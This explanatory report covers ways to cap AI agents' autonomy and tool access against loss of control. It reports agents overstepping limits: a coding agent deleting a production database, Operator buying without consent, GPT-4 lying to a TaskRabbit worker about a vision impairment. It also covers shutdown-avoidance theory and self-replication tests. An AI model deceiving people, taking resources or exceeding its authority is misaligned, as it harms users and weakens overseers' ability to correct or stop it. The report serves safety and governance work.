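# Limiting the Autonomy and Tool Access of Deployed AI Agents to Prevent Loss of Control

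## The risk and the three kinds of restriction

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to complete a task. A tool is any interface that lets a model read from or act on something outside itself, such as a browser, a code interpreter or an airline's booking system. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, but an agent with more freedom to act can also do more damage when it goes wrong. The most serious form of this risk is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

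Developers and regulators respond by limiting what agents may do and by changing what the underlying models tend to do. They limit agents mainly in three ways: capping how far an agent can act without a person, connecting models to outside applications in phases, and assessing the risk before a third party builds a model into its own product.

### How a language model becomes an agent

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which is based on the model directing its own process and tool use. A system that asks its user before every step fits Anthropic's definition fairly well but OpenAI's rather poorly. There is less disagreement about the underlying technology.

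A language model alone takes in text and produces text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe what turns it into an agent: a program, the harness, that runs the model in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and planning again. Further software, the scaffold, supplies particular tools and memory. (They use "plan" as shorthand for output that would look like planning if a person produced it, and make no claim about what goes on inside.)

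Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon for a conference from 12 to 15 May, for under 900 euros. The harness sends the model this request with a list of the available tools and the details each one needs. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names the flight-search tool and fills in the cities and dates. This text has no effect in the world until the harness reads it and runs the search. The harness then adds the fares to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The next output might call the calendar tool to check for a meeting on the morning of the 12th. Later calls might search for hotels, use the payment tool and email the conference organisers. When the model produces ordinary text without a tool call, the harness shows that text to the user and the loop ends. The whole sequence of actions is called a trajectory.

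Every action in that trajectory passes through software that someone other than the model controls, which makes restriction possible. Whoever runs the harness can leave the payment tool off the tool list, refuse any charge above a set amount, or hold the call until the user approves it. Leaving tools off the list is a weaker safeguard when some of the remaining tools allow far more than their names suggest. For example, a single entry for "browser" covers every website the browser can reach.

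Mistakes can also have worse consequences when a model acts through tools. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, point out that nobody can filter an email after an agent has sent it. Errors also compound, because each action changes what the model reads next. If the agent misreads the conference date, it buys the wrong flight, books a hotel to match, and then tells the organisers the wrong arrival date.

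As early as 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* noted that putting a general-purpose model into an input-output loop with its environment can be enough to make an autonomous system, and advised against building one without verified supervision. By mid-2026, Reid and colleagues had found commercial agents appearing in most industry sectors.

### Autonomy, affordances, overreach and power-seeking

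Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing, approving or watching its steps. It differs from capability. A mediocre model with a credit card and no supervisor has much more autonomy than a brilliant model that needs a person to approve each action.

Affordances are what a model can do in a given setting with its tools, permissions, network access and running time. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly and treats permissions separately, which is useful in practice. In its example, an agent can open a social media site and read the posts but is not authorized to publish. The travel agent might likewise be able to reach the airline's payment page without being authorized to pay.

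Overreach means that an agent goes beyond what it was authorised to do while pursuing an assigned task. An agent that buys a business-class seat for 2,000 euros when economy has sold out has overreached, whether the model misread the budget or ranked finishing the trip above staying within it. Power-seeking is a narrower term for gaining or keeping resources, access or freedom from interference because these help with many different goals. An agent would be seeking power if it stored the user's card details for later or raised its own spending limit before it needed to. According to the theory behind this concern, a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire such things because they are useful for almost any objective.

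The evidence for overreach is much firmer than the evidence for power-seeking. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties, including self-preservation and strategic deception, that would contribute to loss of control through power-seeking. They judged such a loss of control "weakly plausible" for systems available up to mid-2025. This rating reflects the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Many of the experiments used artificial set-ups, and none scored high on whether its findings would apply to real use.

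A spending cap on an agent's card works the same way whatever the reason the agent overspends. This is a large part of the appeal of restriction, since people can stop an agent without first working out why it went too far.

### What counts as loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the failure must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes in full, covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists power-seeking behaviour among the possible origins. The International AI Safety Report's definition is much narrower, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a coding agent that wiped a company's production database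 despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's wording covers that case, while the report's definition excludes it because people regained control easily.

Stix and colleagues prefer to grade events by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. They found only 12 scenarios in the literature concrete enough to estimate the losses. Eight were in the middle grade, where the damage is great but containable, and four ended in human extinction. They call an event "deviation" if it causes less than roughly 1.4 billion dollars in losses, a threshold they adapted from a US national risk assessment. On this scale, nothing agents had done in the real world by late 2025 amounted to loss of control.

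Researchers also disagree about whether loss of control requires an AI system to do anything hostile. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes people passively ceding control as well as AI systems undermining it, whereas Uuk and colleagues consider only systems that resist oversight. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) depart furthest from the usual view in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control of something they depend on, such as the food supply, without any AI gaining it. For example, a travel company whose staff have forgotten how to rebook stranded passengers by hand would lose control if its AI agents stopped working, even if no agent had resisted anyone.

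Access limits do little about that kind of dependence, because a company may be unable to manage without an agent even if the agent's permissions are perfectly narrow. Restrictions do help with actions an agent might take that people need to be able to prevent, halt or undo.

### The three measures applied to the trip

A cap on independent action usually combines approval gates with narrower access. An approval gate is a point at which an agent must stop until a person permits the next action. The travel agent could search and compare freely, but the harness would hold the payment call and show the user the fare, the dates and the refund terms. Narrower access follows the security rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its present task needs. The travel agent might get a card that declines charges over 900 euros and a calendar it can read but not edit. If it writes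 code to compare fares, that code can run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the code from affecting anything outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that combines the same two kinds of limit, restricting long tasks and self-assigned sub-goals as well as function calls and web browsing. Use of such limits looks uneven in practice. Nine of the 35 participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agent products, described controlling which data and tools their agents could reach.

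Phased connection, or staged access, means opening a model or tool to a few users or uses first, and to more only after someone has reviewed the results. A travel company might begin with flight search alone for fifty of its own employees, add refundable reservations a month later, and connect the payment system only once the logs show no problems. Even if the model and tools were the same as in a full launch, an early error in reading dates would reach fifty people instead of a million. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways attackers can reach agents, recommends adding capabilities gradually, requiring human approval for sensitive actions until the measurements meet their targets, and being able to roll back each change. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) offers smaller companies a similar rule of thumb, that they should increase autonomy only when they strengthen the controls.

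Risk assessment before integration addresses gaps in what the model's developer and the integrator each know. An integrator is a third party that builds another company's model into its own product or systems. The developer knows how the model behaved in tests but may never have seen the travel company's payment system, and the travel company knows little about the model. An assessment would cover which tools the agent will have, whose data it will handle, whether anyone has tested the model on this sort of work, and who can switch it off. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) calls for thorough testing of third-party systems and clear, complete instructions for their use. The findings of an assessment can change the product's design before it is built. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating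 agents that organisations build for themselves, puts a typical tool-using agent in its high-risk tier, mainly because calls to outside services extend what the agent can reach and create more routes by which data can leave. A travel company that got such a rating might decide to launch without the email tool.

### Restriction, alignment training and monitoring

Alignment training changes what a model tends to do, while restriction changes how the system handles requests in the model's output. Monitoring means observing what the agent does, sometimes with the power to stop it.

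A user told Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item without asking. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as buying goods. This training made Operator likely to ask but did not guarantee it, whereas a gate in the payment software would have held the purchase regardless of the model's output.

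Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, puts the distinction into a formula. At each attempt t, the probability of an effect outside the agent's authorised scope is

e_t = a_t × b_t

where a_t is the probability that the agent tries something out of scope and b_t is the probability that the environment lets the attempt through. Training works mainly on a, and restriction mainly on b. Halving either one halves e. A monitor that can end the run adds a separate probability, d_t, of stopping the agent before anything escapes; a monitor that only records leaves the risk in that run where it was.

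Two sets of evaluation results show that the factors can vary separately. In a study of tool access that Bouke re-expresses in these terms, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, so the environment stopped about half of the attempts. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) gave agents legitimate, solvable tasks and varied whether the rules limiting the agent had degraded and whether a tool for breaking them was available. By Bouke's account, 55% of runs ended in a violation when both conditions held, and no other combination exceeded 9.33%. In additional domains, restoring the original rules reduced the violation rate from 62% to zero while the risky tools stayed available.

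An instruction in a prompt is not a restriction, because nothing enforces it and it can be lost, so that last result does not show that clear instructions are enough. Li and colleagues describe how software that summarises a long conversation to save space may drop a line such as "confirm before acting". *The Missing Boundary* reports a violation rate of 87% when the authorisation rules were deliberately left out of such summaries.

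The number of attempts matters as well. If the chances stay constant from one attempt to the next, Bouke's probability of an escape within K attempts is

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

where h adds up all the ways a run can end: finishing the task, stopping safely, escaping, or a monitor's intervention. Let each attempt carry a 1% chance of escape and a 1% chance of success, with no other ending possible. Ten attempts then give about a 9% chance of escape, and unlimited attempts give 50%. Now suppose that no fare under 900 euros exists. Success drops out, and unless the agent can give up or a monitor can halt it, an escape becomes certain in the long run. An honest way to fail is therefore a safety feature in its own right.

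The chances will not stay constant in real runs, and Bouke cautions that a and b are not cleanly separate, since what an agent attempts depends on which tools it has and what has already failed. Data for separating them are also scarce. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations Bouke audited, only 11 recorded and scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones.

Restriction can work when training has not. Uuk and colleagues observe that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but that sufficient safeguards might also control a misaligned one. Stix and colleagues add that restriction is practical, because anyone can check whether a booking agent needs access to a mailbox, whereas researchers do not agree on which capabilities or tendencies lead to loss of control, or at what level. Stix and colleagues also concede that limits make agents less useful, which creates pressure to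 loosen them, and that a sufficiently advanced system might persuade people to grant it more access or find a way around the limits.

### Four settings of use

The same limit does different work depending on where the agent runs. Take a rule that an agent may not reach the open internet.

In training, developers adjust the model by scoring its attempts at practice tasks. The rule keeps those attempts away from real websites, and a leak can do lasting harm because a shortcut that raises the score may become a habit. In evaluation, testers measure what the model can or will do, and they sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. Requiring approval for every step would distort the results, so they rely almost entirely on the sandbox to contain the model. In internal deployment, the company that developed a model uses it in-house, often before public release. The rule conflicts with this work because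 staff want agents that can fetch documentation and run code on company machines. After public release, the developer shares the decision with integrators and users. Reid and colleagues note that consumers who run broad, open-ended agents approve that use for themselves, without review by a compliance department.

Most publicly known incidents of agents exceeding their limits happened before release. Bouke collected 22 documented incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. Twelve took place in evaluations, six in internal tests, three in training or similar environments, and one in deployment. The internal tests include staged experiments, so they are not equivalent to internal deployment. The counts do not show that released products are safer, because Bouke included only incidents with a primary source, such as a report from a developer or government body, and a business whose agent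 misbehaves probably has less reason to publish one.

Test findings about the model are more likely to apply to the finished product than findings about the test environment. For example, the product may not share a security hole found in a test network, but a model's tendency to keep trying after a refusal is more likely to carry over. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so good behaviour in an evaluation is weaker evidence about the released product than it used to be.

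## How autonomy and tools make power-seeking possible

Concern about power-seeking predates language-model agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

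In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence, and he lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi doesn't value money in itself, but it has a reason to acquire money because money buys computers that can calculate more digits. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then calculate none.

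Bostrom argues that an agent's reasons to seek resources or greater intelligence depend on its situation. If resources are hard to get, the agent may do better to use what it already has on the task. If it has reliable expert advice, it may gain little from becoming more intelligent. Bostrom was writing mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence, since a better reasoner is more likely to find useful means to its goals. These conditions matter a good deal for present agents, because their tools and permissions largely determine what they can do easily. An agent with a company card and an open network connection can easily open a second cloud account, which is close to impossible for an agent that can only search for flights.

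Autonomy also makes power-seeking possible, because gaining power usually takes several steps that pay off later, and an agent that runs for hours without approval has time to take them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades autonomy on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving vehicles. At the lowest level, a system can act only as a person dictates. Such a system might still produce a good plan for obtaining an administrator's password, but a person would have to carry it out.

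### A theorem about optimal policies

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize the argument using Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The model has a finite set of states, and each action leads to a next state, possibly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, and at γ = 1 only the long-run average counts.

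They define the power of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect from s under reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to either of two dead ends has a POWER of 2/3, because the higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3.

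The main theorem concerns where optimal policies end up when γ = 1. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, meaning that swapping the labels on some pairs of states turns D′ into part of D. Suppose also that neither set shares states with the other outcomes that could be optimal. Then

P(D) ≥most P(D′)

where P(D) is the probability that some optimal policy ends up in D. The word "most" has an exact meaning. Take any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and list every distinct way of reshuffling the rewards among the states. The reshufflings that favour D are at least as numerous as those that favour D′.

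The paper became well known for its application to shutdown. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so it counts as a single outcome. If several other lasting outcomes are within reach, optimal policies avoid shutdown under most reshufflings of the reward function. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unlike the game's real score.

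The proof assumes that the world is finite, that the agent observes it completely, and that the agent's policy is exactly optimal. The version above also ignores discounting. A companion result covers every discount rate but requires a stricter symmetry between the agent's options.

### One account and three tools

A small example shows what the theorem implies for access limits. Suppose an agent can either finish with the access it has, which leads to one lasting outcome, or gain an account that opens k tools, each leading to one further outcome. The outcomes' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and there is no discounting, so only the final outcome matters.

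There are k + 1 outcomes, ties have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to carry the highest reward. The account leads to k of them, so

P(the account is the best choice) = k/(k + 1)

With three tools, the highest reward is behind the account in 3/4 of cases. This holds for any four different reward values, because 18 of the 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes put the highest value behind the account.

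The last column of the table shows the average value of the best outcome still available to the agent after we restrict it, assuming rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| What the agent can reach | Chance that the account is the best choice | Average value of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Account with three tools | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Account with two tools | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| No account | 0 | 1/2 |

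Removing one tool lowers the chance by only 1/12. In general, going from k tools to k − 1 lowers it by 1/(k(k + 1)), which is about a hundredth of a percentage point when the account gives access to a hundred tools. Removing the account lowers the chance to zero regardless of the number of tools, so it reduces the incentive to gain access much more than removing individual tools does.

Both restrictions remove options but leave the agent's rewards, and therefore its motives, unchanged. After the account is removed, the outcome with the highest reward still requires it in three cases out of four. If a forgotten password or a software bug restores access, using the account is again the best choice in those cases.

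Closing the route also reduces the agent's usefulness more than removing one tool does. If the rewards measure what the user wants as well, losing the account lowers the average best result from 0.8 to 0.5, while losing one tool lowers it to 0.75. The example counts outcomes regardless of how harmful they are. If one of the three tools can move money, removing it may prevent most of the possible damage, even though the account remains nearly as attractive as before.

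An optimal agent does not always seek more power. Turner and colleagues constructed a small environment in which one action leads to a state with more POWER than its alternative (3/4 against 2/3), yet is optimal for only a third of reward functions and a detour for the rest. This suggests that an agent that already has a direct, narrow route to what its task needs has less reason to gain broad access first, though the theorem does not prove this for real systems. For example, a travel-booking agent that can read the calendar does not need an administrator's account to check a date.

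### Do the theorems describe trained models?

Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad (2026) further argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that counting reward functions describes what would be optimal if rewards were assigned to states at random, which is not how training assigns them.

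Thorstad gives the example of a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. In principle, the two values could have been swapped, but his upbringing makes that very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the number of ways his values could be rearranged to favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to favour it.

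He also proposes a variation on the shutdown problem in which the single shutdown state is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If that prediction is sound, engineers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. But if a capable agent would value all the sheep-counting states equally, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The toy case has the same weakness. If the three tools lead to outcomes that always carry the same reward, those outcomes count as one, and the chance that the account is best falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

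One published reply, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), is that later work extended the results beyond perfect optimisers to a class of sub-optimal policies and to agents that learn internal goals of their own. This makes the results more relevant to trained agents, but it does not show which goals training produces. On that point, Turner and colleagues reply that designers do try to specify good rewards, but that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

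Experiments provide some indirect evidence both for and against power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise a game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But a game is very different from a company network, and an answer to a direct question is weak evidence about what a model does with tools during a long task.

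Much of Thorstad's case targets the larger claim that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent could find power useful without going that far, just as plenty of people find money useful but would not rob a bank. He also cites the philosopher Gallow, whose formal work finds some tendency for agents to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. These are good arguments against inferring catastrophe from the theorem. They matter less for access limits, since an agent that takes even one credential it should not have is already a problem for the company that runs it.

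*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations an agent's options can't be usefully ranked by power, so instrumental convergence doesn't predict which one the agent will choose. It is more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If that is right, limiting access blocks individual actions and also keeps agents out of the situations where instrumental convergence is most predictive.

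*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that penalising visible power-seeking during training may teach a model to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely, because power often helps to produce results that earn reward.

### Early tests of replication and resource gathering

By March 2023, OpenAI's safety testing covered power-seeking. The system card in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) repeats the claim that power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions, and describes a trial by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside organisation to which OpenAI gave early access. ARC tested whether the model could replicate and acquire resources autonomously, which is one form of power-seeking.

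ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account with a language-model provider, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to disrupt. ARC also set separate tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

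The versions ARC tested were ineffective at autonomous replication. This preliminary result came from an evaluation before release, in which ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which had a longer context window and in some cases solved problems better. The system card says a reliable judgement requires further experiments with the released model and with ARC's own fine-tuning.

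In one famous episode, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that the full account shows heavy human scaffolding, so the episode is poor evidence of independent scheming. It does show that an agent that can message and persuade people can get them to do things it has no tool for, even if its code runs in a sandbox.

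Around the time OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, a separate tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching papers, looking up molecules, planning chemical syntheses and checking what suppliers sold. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the tester used GPT-4 with these tools to find similar compounds for sale. A few well-chosen tools made this specific task feasible with a model that had failed at an open-ended one.

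*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The paper came from METR, which grew out of ARC's evaluation team. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% on such tasks across 100 trials, although it completed some of the substeps.

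### Later results on self-replication

Scores on the component skills then rose quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI added that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" and that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

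According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute ran the five best-performing models on RepliBench, its benchmark for the skills needed for self-replication, in the third quarter of 2025. The models were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. The tests took place in controlled, simplified environments, and AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

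The 60% and GPT-4o's 0% are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. Success rates on separate skills also overstate a model's chance of completing a full replication. If replication took four stages and a model had an independent 60% chance of passing each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Still, the rise in scores makes GPT-4's failure less reassuring than it once was. The real-world caveat applies to models of late 2025, and a developer cannot assume that it holds for their successors.

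In ARC's trial, the testers supplied the server, the money and the provider account. A product can be released without any of them. As models get better at using these resources, protection has to depend more on withholding them.

### Persistence without a drive for power

An agent can overreach without seeking power. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. His example is that most people find it useful to fill out tax returns but have no drive to do so.

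He also shows how a modest goal can lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. Suppose an agent maximises its expected success at making exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check the count, then check again in case the first check was faulty. Each check raises its expected success by less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action scores higher, it keeps checking and keeps acquiring the means to check.

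Ordinary overreach needs even less. Suppose the travel-booking agent's payment fails, and it finds a colleague's card details in a shared folder and uses them. It may only be trying to complete the booking, with no plan to keep the card or use it for anything else. An observer often cannot tell this from power-seeking based on a single action, so the 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their limits do not by themselves show a drive for power.

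A permission that keeps the agent out of the shared folder works whether the agent is merely persisting at its task or gaining access for later use, and so does the spending cap on its card. The developer's other measures should depend on which of these the agent is doing. If it is merely persisting, a way to report honestly that it could not finish may be enough. An agent that gains access for later use has reason to continue after the task is over, so its credentials should expire when the task ends. Either agent may try the same barrier many times, so a limit that only deters the first attempt will not stop it.

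## Limiting what an agent does without human approval

An agent that keeps trying to get past a barrier gets further when nobody is watching, so the first of the three measures limits how much an agent can do before a person approves the next step, or is at least able to stop it. Developers can set that limit almost anywhere. How much control it gives people depends on how carefully they read the agent's approval requests, and the evidence on that is not encouraging.

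### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, even though better models can do more on their own. With the same model, tools and computer, a developer can build an agent that asks for approval before every step or one that never asks.

They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends largely on tools. An agent that works through sums in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. An agent that has a browser and a code interpreter but checks its plans with the user has more agency and less autonomy. A developer who is worried about an agent can therefore reduce one without reducing the other.

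Grading autonomy also helps whoever oversees agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without grades, the same rules would cover an agent that runs a fixed workflow and one that decides for itself what to do next. Such rules would either burden the first unnecessarily or leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of the second.

### One task at five levels

The scale Feng and colleagues propose has five levels, each defined by the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a single request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022, and keep the model and its tools the same throughout.

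At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code completions once the user starts working on a dataset. It carries out only what the user has asked for or approved.

At level 2, the user becomes a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. They divide the work, so the agent reads and summarises reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. The user can take over the agent's part at any time, for example if it starts citing references that don't exist.

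At level 3, the agent leads and the user is a consultant. The agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can comment, pause the agent and have it redo a step, but may not be able to take over the work or edit it freely.

The user of a level 4 agent acts as an approver. The agent shows its plan without waiting for comments and contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for an action, such as logging in to a database. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual, bullet-pointed format, which the user can accept or reject.

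At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent picks the research questions, downloads the data, runs the analysis and polishes the report. The user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

The levels differ most in how the agent handles an obstacle. When the level 2 agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. A level 5 agent keeps trying until it gets through or finds another way. It might find a free copy on the author's website, but the same persistence might lead it to overreach by using a password from somebody's notes.

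Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent can have an approver and count as level 4 even if no person approves anything.

### A certificate for each agent

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the levels useful to outsiders. The issuer would be a third party, which could be a government body such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The third party would then run its own private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a certificate setting the highest level at which that agent may operate.

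The certificate would apply only to one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. A change to any of these could invalidate it. For example, adding a tool that edits a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, though it might go faster if the change was minor. Developers often revise prompts and swap models, so under a strict reading many certificates would not last long.

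Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's autonomy level by starting it on a set of tasks with no help. If it succeeds, it is level 5. If it fails, a standby user begins to grant approvals, then gives advice, and so on, until the agent succeeds, and the type of help it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail to finish alone either because its software makes it wait for a person or because it isn't capable enough. Only the software restriction is a safeguard, because a more capable model may not need the help.

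Feng and colleagues also expect certificates to improve developers' safety frameworks, some of which judge risk by whether an agent can complete certain tasks alone. If the task is earning money, a level 5 agent meets the threshold and a level 4 agent does not, even though the level 4 agent may need only one click from its user to do the same thing. The two agents are then about equally risky but get different results on a pass-or-fail test.

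### Permission and accountability

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil rate each agent twice, once for what it can do (C1 to C5) and once for what the company permits it to do (A1 to A5). They base this on how companies treat employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need a manager's approval. The permitted level depends on how much accountability the company will accept if things go wrong.

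| Permitted level | What people do | What the agent may do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out the task, calling on the agent | One bounded task per call | An error that the caller can correct |
| A2 | Make the decisions and act on them | Recommend, without acting | Bad advice that leads to a worse decision |
| A3 | Supervise | Multi-step work with approval, a way to undo it, or other mitigation | An unwanted action, usually with limited harm |
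| A4 | Set goals and constraints in advance | Open-ended work, some of it irreversible, without approval of each step | A flaw in the design or specification |
| A5 | Set policies | Decide and act within those policies | A gap in governance or accountability |

Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale is closer to A3 than to A4. A level 4 agent still asks before consequential actions, whereas an A4 agent may take an irreversible action without asking anyone.

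To choose a level, reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level they can choose. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they consider lower ones. If even A1 is too risky, the company should redesign the application before using it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

The paper describes two systems in use at the company, each running one level below its ceiling. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could work towards a goal unsupervised (C4), but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The second answers engineers' questions about oil-field equipment. It can plan and call tools (C3), but it only gives advice (A2) because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

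These cases show how a company might apply the scheme, but not whether it prevented any accidents. The first also shows that reversibility is hard to define. Zheng and colleagues call the repairs reversible, and a repair itself can be undone, but if another system has already used the corrupted data, the effects of that use remain.

### Gates, caps and supervised sessions

OpenAI built approval gates into Operator, its consumer web-browsing agent. The *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the harm. Operator could search for shoes without approval but was supposed to ask before buying them, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI barred it from buying or selling stocks.

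Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical tasks and found 13 troublesome errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. In the other five, the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, ordered the wrong food, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

After OpenAI trained the model to ask for approval before acting, the model did so in 92% of the cases where it should have, across 607 test tasks. OpenAI estimates that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The two figures are so close that OpenAI seems to have counted a mistake as prevented whenever the model asked, which assumes that the user reads the question and spots the problem.

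Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, did better on the most consequential actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it asked for approval in 91% of relevant cases overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. These results come from evaluations of the model's behaviour that involved no users.

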